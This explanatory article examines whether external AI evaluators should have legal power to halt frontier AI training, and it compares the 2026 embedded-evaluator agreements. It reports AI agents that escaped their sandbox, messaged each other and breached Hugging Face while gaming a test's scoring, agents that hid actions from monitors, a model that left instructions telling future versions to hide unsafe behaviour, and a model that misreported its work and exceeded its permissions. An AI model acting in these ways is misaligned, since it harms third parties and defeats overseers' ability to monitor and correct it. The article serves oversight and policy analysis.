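# Stop-Work Authority for External AI Auditors

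## Who reviews frontier AI companies, and why a power to stop them is discussed

Stop-work authority is the legal power to order work to stop. In artificial intelligence, the term refers to a proposal to let an independent outside reviewer make a developer of frontier AI halt a model's training, its use inside the company or its public release. Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose models, and the companies that train them include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Outside reviewers have tested some of these companies' models for several years, usually by invitation. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a few of these reviewers work inside the companies. The agreements followed an incident in July, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into another company's systems, and they raised the question of whether reviewers with inside access should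 also have the power to stop work.

### Where work could stop

Developers build a model in a training run, a computation on many specialised chips that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. A late part of training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the process strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, even if nobody wanted it. Staff save copies of the weights, known as checkpoints, during the run. They can therefore test a model long before training ends, and a developer that halts a run can usually resume it from the last checkpoint.

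Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before any public release. Staff may have the model write code, run experiments or help build its successor, and some models are only ever used internally. Testing also counts as internal deployment, because the model runs on the company's own computers and may be able to act on them. Testers often remove safeguards to measure the model's full capabilities.

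At release, the developer offers the model to the public through an app or a programming interface, or publishes the weights for anyone to download. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own machines, but it cannot recall weights that other people have copied, so a halt may have to come before release to be effective.

Developers test their own models during development and both before and after release, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Outside evaluators tend to be brought in late. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, said evaluators usually get notice 10 to 14 days before a public release. SecureBio, a nonprofit, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model. A voluntary standard adopted by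 several evaluation groups suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

### Evaluators and auditors

Evaluators and auditors both review frontier AI companies. An evaluator tests models and safeguards and reports what it finds. Typically, it gives a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyses the responses for dangerous abilities, such as in hacking or biology, or for bad conduct, such as lying. An auditor checks whether a developer is following a standard, a law or its own published commitments. If an evaluator found that a model could help an amateur break into a bank's network, an auditor would check whether the developer then took the precautions its safety policy promises for such a model. One organisation can do both jobs. METR, the best-known evaluator, also reviews the risk reports that Anthropic writes about its own models.

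The reviewers that come up most often are these:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and has begun to investigate incidents at the companies that make them.
- Apollo Research studies whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions.
- Transluce is a nonprofit AI research group that also evaluates models; its head of governance chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry body.
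- Redwood Research is a nonprofit concerned with the risk that people lose control of AI systems.
- SecureBio tests what models can do in biology.
- The UK AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests frontier models, often before release and with the developers' cooperation.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, does similar work for the American government.

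The field is small, with a few dozen organisations worldwide by one estimate given to NPR. Developers usually use its findings to fix a model and test it again before deciding whether to release it. The developer makes that decision, and the evidence behind it is weaker than the word "test" suggests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to know whether a result holds outside the setting in which evaluators obtained it. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. Mallen still thought there was now fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks to pursue some long-term goal. But a clean result a week before launch is weak evidence of how a model will behave over months of use by millions of people.

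### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model with tools, such as a command line, that let it carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI was running its agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws in software, and had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer.

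According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training runs that began in May and June found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. An internal team noticed examples of both in late May. The leaders who handled the security response in July did not know about the agents' message board, or did not understand what it meant.

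OpenAI disclosed in its longer technical report that its staff came close to stopping the tests. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders linked the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later the agents' traffic knocked out a shared internal service. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day agents were on the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the systems Hugging Face uses to run its business.

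Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, when it began stopping the ExploitGym runs still in progress. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

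OpenAI then let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spend six days on its premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, which carried more than 70,000 messages and files, and estimated that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The attack grew out of attempts to trick the software that scored the test. The agents kept going even though many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198.

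The investigators took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information from what they published. The scope excluded the training runs in May and did not include confirming OpenAI's own report. The account of the missed warnings therefore depends on what OpenAI chose to disclose. Most of it is unflattering to the company, which makes it easier to believe, but outsiders cannot tell from these reports whether it is complete.

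A safety test of the finished model probably would not have caught this. The model behind most of the activity was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so no pre-release check would have been required. The break-in also took place during a test, so a reviewer who waited for the results would have been too late to prevent the harm. The conduct had been building for weeks. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised messaging both became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the prototype, and that training then rewarded some of the cheating. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part, and it too was running without the protections that OpenAI gives its public products.

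Someone could have stopped the work earlier. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have set off an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI over its conduct (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*).

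This was less simple than it looks in hindsight, though. The tests did stop for about two days in early July, but after OpenAI closed the hole it had found and restarted them, the agents found another almost at once. An outside reviewer with the power to halt the run on 27 June would have needed to know about the message board, understand why it mattered and have some idea of what OpenAI should change before resuming. OpenAI's own responders had the best view of the agents that week, and they thought the run could continue.

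### The September pledges

The incident was one of two reasons that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave in September 2026 for slowing AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) begins with the other reason, which is that AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building the next AI systems, and this has sharply sped up progress. Amodei acknowledged that the incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. He presented this as a worry, not a measured forecast. He also did not treat the incident as one company's failure, because similar but milder ones had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

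Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and unilaterally.

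Amodei described the embedded evaluators' job as verifying that a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping assess whether models and the processes that train them are behaving as intended. Including training addresses the weakness that the July incident exposed, because people who follow a model's development might notice in May what a pre-release tester would never see. Amodei did not include halting work among the evaluators' duties. He wrote that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm it, rather than stopping training.

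He had gone further in June. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, The Decoder reported, called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency, patterned on the American aviation regulator, that could block or withdraw models posing unacceptable risk. A company can promise outside testing on its own, as the September pledge did, but giving an agency the power to block models would have required legislation.

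Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly responded, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He promised that OpenAI too would adopt independent evaluators with employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Other commitments followed over the next two months. Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes outside review, and METR began work inside Anthropic. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports that on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. That month, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators be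 one of five elements of a future law.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the material to evaluators, who pass on evidence and conclusions. Their powers matter because the public has to rely on the few people who have seen this material.

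Amodei had cited banking as a precedent, since bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Julie Andersen Hill, a specialist in bank regulation and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, thought the comparison left out the most important difference. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC story, reports her objection that bank examiners can order a bank to give up a line of business, while Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models for several developers, agreed that evaluators have no veto, but thought they can still make sure a company knows the facts when it decides. A reviewer in that position may see a danger weeks before the public does, which raises the question of what it could make the company do.

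## What a power to stop work consists of

A stop order is a legally binding instruction to halt a named activity. Stop-work authority is the legal power to issue stop orders. An order may be binding under a statute or under a contract that the developer signed. An instruction to change something before work continues, such as repairing the monitoring before training resumes, is also a stop order, because the work has to halt until the change is made.

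This section uses "power" in the sense given to it by Wesley Hohfeld, an American law professor. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, Hohfeld (1913) objected that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things. He thought formal definitions of such basic relations unsatisfactory, so he arranged them in pairs, which *Hohfeld on Rights* reproduces as a table. A liberty (Hohfeld's word was "privilege") pairs with the absence of a right, so if one party is at liberty to do something, the other has no right to demand that it refrain. A power pairs with a liability, which here does not mean having to pay damages. The party with the power can, by its own decision, change what the party with the liability is legally bound to do. For example, someone who receives an offer to sell land has a power, because accepting the offer binds the seller.

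An evaluator with stop-work authority can order a developer to halt a training run, and a developer that was free to train then has a legal duty not to. Any evaluator can ask a developer to halt, but a request does not change the developer's legal position. A developer is subject to stop-work authority even if the evaluator never issues an order.

Physical control over a training run is different from the authority to stop it. A technician who can cut the electricity to a data centre can stop a run without that authority. A developer could also give an embedded evaluator a button that pauses training and permit her to press it. If staff may restart the run a minute later, she has only the means and the liberty to pause it. She has a power to stop the run only if pressing the button obliges the company to leave it off.

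### Eight things to specify

A clause saying that "the reviewer may halt unsafe training" might satisfy the definition, but it would settle very little. The people drafting it have eight things to specify:

- the holder, meaning the person or body that may issue the order, and whether one member of a team can do so alone;
- the activity covered, which might be one training run, every use of a model inside the company, or its release;
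- the trigger, which is the finding or event that entitles the holder to act;
- the standard of proof, or how sure the holder must be that the trigger has occurred;
- the duration, after which the order lapses unless the holder renews it;
- the lifting condition, which is what the developer must show before work resumes, and to whom;
- the appeal, including whether the work stays stopped while somebody hears it;
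- the sanction for disobeying.

OpenAI adopted an internal rule in August 2026 that specifies some of these. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring software that examines what models do during training and testing. If the software identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The trigger is fairly clear, and the standard of proof favours stopping, since unresolved doubt is enough. But the people who hold this power are employees whom the company can overrule, and OpenAI's expectation that they pause is weaker than a legal duty.

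The rule may also have failed an early test. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around network restrictions during a training exercise. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that an automatic safety switch did not trigger and that staff shut the exercise down by hand two and a half hours after the alert. If that alert was of the highest priority, the staff acted two hours late, and no outsider had a legal right to complain.

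The choice of standard can decide whether an order is possible at all. When the 27 June alert came, a reviewer could have shown that there was unexplained activity, but nobody could have proved that OpenAI's agents were about to attack another company. A developer two weeks from launch can also defeat an order just by appealing, if the appeal suspends the order and takes two weeks.

A drafter might easily forget the condition for lifting a stop order, because it applies after the danger seems to have passed. In early July, OpenAI restarted its tests after two days, and a stop order without such a condition would have allowed it to do so.

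### One finding in seven situations

Reviewers can influence a developer in six ways that are weaker than a stop order, and a hypothetical example helps show the difference. Suppose a developer is three weeks from the end of a reinforcement learning run in which agents write and execute code. Its monitoring software is supposed to inspect every action. A reviewer discovers that when an agent starts a second program in the background, the software misses what that program does. The reviewer calculates that about 2 percent of the past week's actions went unseen, and nobody knows what they were.

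The example resembles a real case. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that agents could have used a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before August, OpenAI had not monitored all of its training runs that used tools.

If the reviewer has only a right of access, the developer must let it see the logs but can continue the run without asking what the reviewer found.

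A reviewer that may also give private advice can tell the head of safety about the gap and urge a halt. At most, the developer must listen. The advice still puts some pressure on the developer, which can no longer claim it didn't know about the gap if one of the unseen actions turns out to have hurt somebody.

A right to publish lets the reviewer make its report public without the developer's consent, though the developer may have a right to redact specified information first. The developer can continue training while customers, journalists and politicians read the report. Publication is also poorly suited to this finding, because a detailed account of an unfixed vulnerability would help anyone who wanted to exploit it. A responsible reviewer would withhold the details until the developer had fixed the vulnerability, and the training run might be over by then.

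Under comply or explain, the developer must either adopt the reviewer's recommendation or give written reasons for refusing it. If it gives reasons, it can continue the run. For example, it could write that 2 percent is tolerable because the agents have no internet connection. The reasons may be bad, but someone at the company has to write them down, and a court or regulator can read them later.

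The reviewer might instead have a right to refer the matter to a regulator. The developer then has no new duty until the regulator acts, and the regulator can impose only what its own powers allow. A referral is nearly as good as a stop order if the regulator can order a halt and replies within a day, but if the regulator takes a month, the run finishes before it acts.

A required approval is a certificate or consent that the law or a contract requires before an activity may proceed. The reviewer can withhold it, and the effect depends on which step needs it. If only the release needs approval, the developer must not release the model but can train for the remaining three weeks without fixing the hole. If each stage of training needs approval, the developer has to stop the run at the next stage.

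In Hohfeld's terms, this reviewer's power is to grant approval, which turns the developer's duty not to proceed into a liberty to proceed. Refusing leaves the duty in place. If the reviewer is ill, overworked or undecided, work that needs approval waits, while work that only a stop order can halt continues. A required approval can therefore be the stronger instrument before a release. It is weaker against work that already has approval, unless the reviewer can also revoke that approval. Revoking an approval on which current work depends creates a new duty to stop, so a reviewer who can do this has stop-work authority, even if it is called something else.

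Finally, suppose that the reviewer does have stop-work authority over training. If it orders a halt, the developer must stop the run until it meets the condition for lifting the order. It might have to show, for example, that the repaired software catches every background program the reviewer planted. The developer can appeal if it thinks that a 2 percent gap didn't justify the halt, but it must stop the run in the meantime unless the terms suspend the order during an appeal.

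### Hard cases

If an evaluator publishes a damaging report the day before a launch and the developer cancels, the report has as much effect as any stop order could have, and possibly more than an order backed by a trivial fine. But the evaluator has not exercised stop-work authority, because the developer could lawfully have launched anyway. If a contract or statute forbade release after an adverse report, publishing the report would create a duty not to release, and the evaluator would have stop-work authority even if nobody called it that.

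A developer's promise to obey a reviewer is harder to classify when the developer may withdraw it. Anthropic had promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it rolled back that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That commitment gave no reviewer the right to issue orders, but a company could abandon a promise to obey a reviewer just as easily.

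A reviewer has stop-work authority only if the developer can't cancel an existing order by withdrawing its promise to comply. If the developer can receive an order, withdraw its promise and resume training the same day, the order adds only a procedural step. If a binding contract requires ninety days' notice of withdrawal, the reviewer has stop-work authority for at least ninety days, which is long enough to affect a particular training run or release. The reviewer has much less influence over what the company does the following year.

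An evaluator whose only recourse is to resign has a legal power, since resigning releases both sides from their contract, but that power does not extend to the training run. If the evaluator resigns, the developer keeps training and the evaluator can no longer observe the run. Resignation could halt the work only if a law or another contract required an evaluator to be present, and in that case the evaluator's continued presence would amount to a required approval.

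### How AI Assurance Levels differ from powers

People also grade reviewers by how deeply they can check a company, but this doesn't measure their power. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At the lower levels, an auditor relies more on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system, while at the higher levels it takes less on trust and examines more of the organisation.

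AAL-1 represents the best current practice and is the recommended baseline for frontier AI. AAL-2, the proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers, involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. An AAL-4 auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the audited company. Nobody can yet carry out an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit, because the technical methods and organisational arrangements do not exist.

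None of the levels determines what a developer must do after a bad result. An AAL-4 auditor with only a right to publish could establish that the monitoring misses 2 percent of agents' actions and that the company had hidden this, but could not order the run to stop. A legislature could also give an AAL-1 auditor the power to halt training. That would be risky because an auditor that depends on the company for its information might have to take the company's word that a repair worked when deciding whether to lift an order.

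Some of the paper's other proposals would be useful in designing a stop. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors in an audit, which might settle some disputes before they reached an appeal. They also want audit conclusions to expire automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. If a law required a current audit for training, work would have to stop when the audit expired, without anyone ordering it. The paper also proposes a new body, an "auditor of auditors", but its power would be to revoke auditors' accreditation, not to stop companies' work.

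### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

OpenAI halted parts of its own work several times in 2026, and the halts differed a good deal in what they covered:

- By 20 July it had suspended staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks, after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured. It restored limited access after adding new tests and closer monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).
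- Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could access the internet. It then decided separately for each workload whether it could resume.
- It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring.
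- It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products were continuing by 18 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).
- After the escape of 20 September, it stopped the affected run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, in the words that NDTV Profit quotes. Inference means running a model rather than training it. Reinforcement learning and internal inference resumed on 1 October, which OpenAI counted as an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.
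- On 28 September it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond the tasks that it had permission to perform.

The two-week pause would not have prevented the July attack because it covered only models "intended for deployment", which excluded the research prototype behind most of the attack. A reviewer with authority over only those models would have had to leave the prototype running. The halt in the research clusters would have covered the prototype, because OpenAI defined that halt by what a model could do and connect to, regardless of whether it planned to sell the model.

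The September wording is ambiguous because "with tool-use" could limit the whole list or only the last item, inference. If it limits only inference, OpenAI stopped all training of its most capable models. If it limits the whole list, OpenAI could have continued any training that did not involve tools. The ambiguity does little harm in a company's announcement about itself, since the company knows what it meant, but in a stop order the parties would end up arguing about it while the disputed work continued.

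Shelving a release leaves the most room for work to continue. OpenAI could keep training GPT-6.1 Astra and using it internally, subject to any other pauses. A model can exceed its permissions on its developer's own systems. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. That makes sense for a product, but the July incident happened inside the company.

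It was unclear how long this halt would last. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) described a cancellation, but in November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time.

OpenAI made all these decisions itself. In its November account, it also said that its safety determinations may go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees. When the company delayed work on the original Astra model in August, it told the White House, but a White House official described that to Axios as voluntary.

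OpenAI also decided when each halt should end. It restarted the large run on 28 August because it had put new safety and security requirements in place, and 23 days later an agent got past its network controls. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. An outside reviewer might have approved the same restart. For the October restart, OpenAI required itself to validate that it had closed the gap and to attack its own systems to look for others, and it judged for itself that it had met both conditions.

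In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave OpenAI a fair amount of credit for holding the model back, but argued that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. The halts are decent evidence that a developer will sometimes accept costs and delay without an order. But they depended entirely on OpenAI's willingness. If it had decided in September to keep training, no reviewer's objection would have obliged it to stop.

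## What evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI may do, and what their findings changed

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on terms with outside evaluators in October and November 2026. The evaluators may examine unreleased models and publish at least some of their findings, though OpenAI restricts them much more than Anthropic does. The reported terms don't let evaluators require changes or stop work, so their influence depends on what they can find out and how freely they can discuss it.

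### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. A Reuters report carried by CNA describes their access as roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend).

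METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, which CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. If Anthropic removes something, METR may say publicly what kind of information it was and whether the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information.

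If METR found that Anthropic's monitoring missed 2 percent of its agents' actions, none of the reported categories would let Anthropic remove that figure just because it was embarrassing. The exclusion of architecture could cause more trouble. If a developer redesigned a model to do less of its reasoning in readable text, monitors that read the text would catch less. METR could probably measure the drop, but it might be unable to explain the cause, or even learn it.

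METR had less freedom earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information it could disclose.

Anthropic did not offer the new terms at once. In the week of the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on. The companies' fear has some basis, since attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, a credential for using public AI models, and had later probed its public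 infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

METR is so far the only evaluator with these rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrowly defined investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
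- The third tier, METR's, adds access like an employee's, with publication rights similar to the second tier's.

SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic could refuse to let it publish the review. A careless report on biology might teach somebody something dangerous, but Anthropic could guard against that with a right to remove dangerous details and doesn't need a right to block the whole review. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review.

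The company was also talking to other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face. It was working on an arrangement with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture. The arrangement would cover model evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model or its safeguards fail.

### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It calls the four organisations "embedded assessors" and presents the work as a first phase. Each has a different task and different terms.

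Apollo's terms are the best documented. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI has already seen similar behaviour. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that told future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

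Apollo will examine four claims, which thezvi quotes from OpenAI's announcement:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their controls.
- Strong evaluations and adversarial testing do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

OpenAI will give Apollo relevant code, datasets and results from reinforcement learning runs, including the rewards and any available reasoning. Apollo can also test intermediate checkpoints with its own questions. This access covers only agreed models, periods and claims. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. It promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, but OpenAI decides what counts as a security risk, and Apollo can't easily dispute a judgement about material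 it has never seen.

Limits like these weaken a clean result much more than a bad one. A single clear case of a model sabotaging its monitor would disprove the claim that models have not attempted subversion, even if Apollo had seen little else. If Apollo found no such case in the models and weeks that OpenAI agreed to, the claim could still be false. An evaluator with stop-work authority on these terms might well be able to justify a stop order, but would struggle to show that the danger had passed and the order could be lifted.

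OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, the evaluators must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that outsiders discover their blind spots through interviews. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read staff messages on OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list.

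The Hugging Face incident suggests her objection matters, because an evaluator who spoke only to the leaders handling the response might never have heard about the agents' message board.

Apollo also cannot publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, suppose an engineer mentions that part of the monitoring was switched off for a weekend. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs, if its access covers them, or ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it could not publish the remark.

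A fair reason for such a rule is that employees misremember things and talk about systems they don't run. But it also gives OpenAI a good deal of control over the statements that might embarrass it.

Apollo plans two public reports, one on the incentives in training and one on the other three claims. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects what readers can assess, so readers may get a conclusion with a warning that they cannot check it.

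METR's main task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. It can sample from checkpoints and read monitoring alerts and records of what the model did. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this assessment is "less expansive" than one METR had proposed in October. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, of the monitoring system. They were still discussing its scope in November, according to the Argentine news site Infobae.

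Transluce will examine whether the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training are good enough. It has access only to the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. It also plans a 2027 study of how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether a model is ready for release. That study could be more useful than another round of tests, because outsiders know very little about how much an unwelcome result affects these decisions.

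Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models to monitor training runs and help fix undesired behaviour. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some. This looks a lot like contract work to thezvi, who also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's role is probably the least independent of the four, but it may have the quickest effect, because its findings go straight to the people who train the models.

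OpenAI pays Apollo and Goodfire. METR and Transluce take no fee, though they may accept credits for computing or for using OpenAI's models. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments at any company, although several have given it free access.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees these matters for the OpenAI Foundation's board, will have access to the full reports and can speak directly to the evaluators. For a worried evaluator, this may be the most valuable term in the agreements, because evidence that the public will never see can reach people above OpenAI's management. The reported terms do not require the committee to act on that evidence.

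Sam Altman promised evaluators employee-like access, but they do not think OpenAI has provided it. Transluce said its pilot did not meet that standard, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo called its own pilot an ambitious first step but said the terms fell short of what a credible embedded evaluation needs. In December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes took this to mean that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, but the agreement could just as well have been narrow from the start. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, defended the access, saying it was deep and covered the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

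### The agreements compared

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models subvert their controls | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run; monitoring (preliminary) | Quality of alignment tests after training | Behaviour during training runs |
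| **Access** | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk staff | Agreed models, periods and claims | Checkpoints and records from one run | Models, documents and researchers approved in advance | "Deep access", not further defined |
| **Fee from the developer** | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| **Can require a change** | No power reported | No power reported | No power reported | No power reported | No power reported |
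| **Can stop work** | No power reported | No power reported | No power reported | No power reported | No power reported |

Julie Andersen Hill objected to the comparison with banking because these evaluators can only investigate and report. That is still true of all five arrangements, so a company willing to accept a bad report can carry on. METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of the five, because Anthropic knows that METR can see most of what Anthropic's own risk staff see and can publish its conclusions anyway.

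Both companies also choose their evaluators, and could decline to invite back those whose reports they disliked. This gives even evaluators with full freedom to publish some reason to stay on good terms with the company, and more reason if the company pays them.

### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name somebody to oversee it.

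OpenAI connects its four agreements to the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that the agreements support its commitment to "independent assessments of our safety controls". The accord thus helped evaluators gain access. thezvi accepted that the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord, but noticed that OpenAI had not mentioned Altman's pledge of 12 September, which promised considerably more. He took the omission as a sign that the company was retreating from the pledge, but hoped he was wrong.

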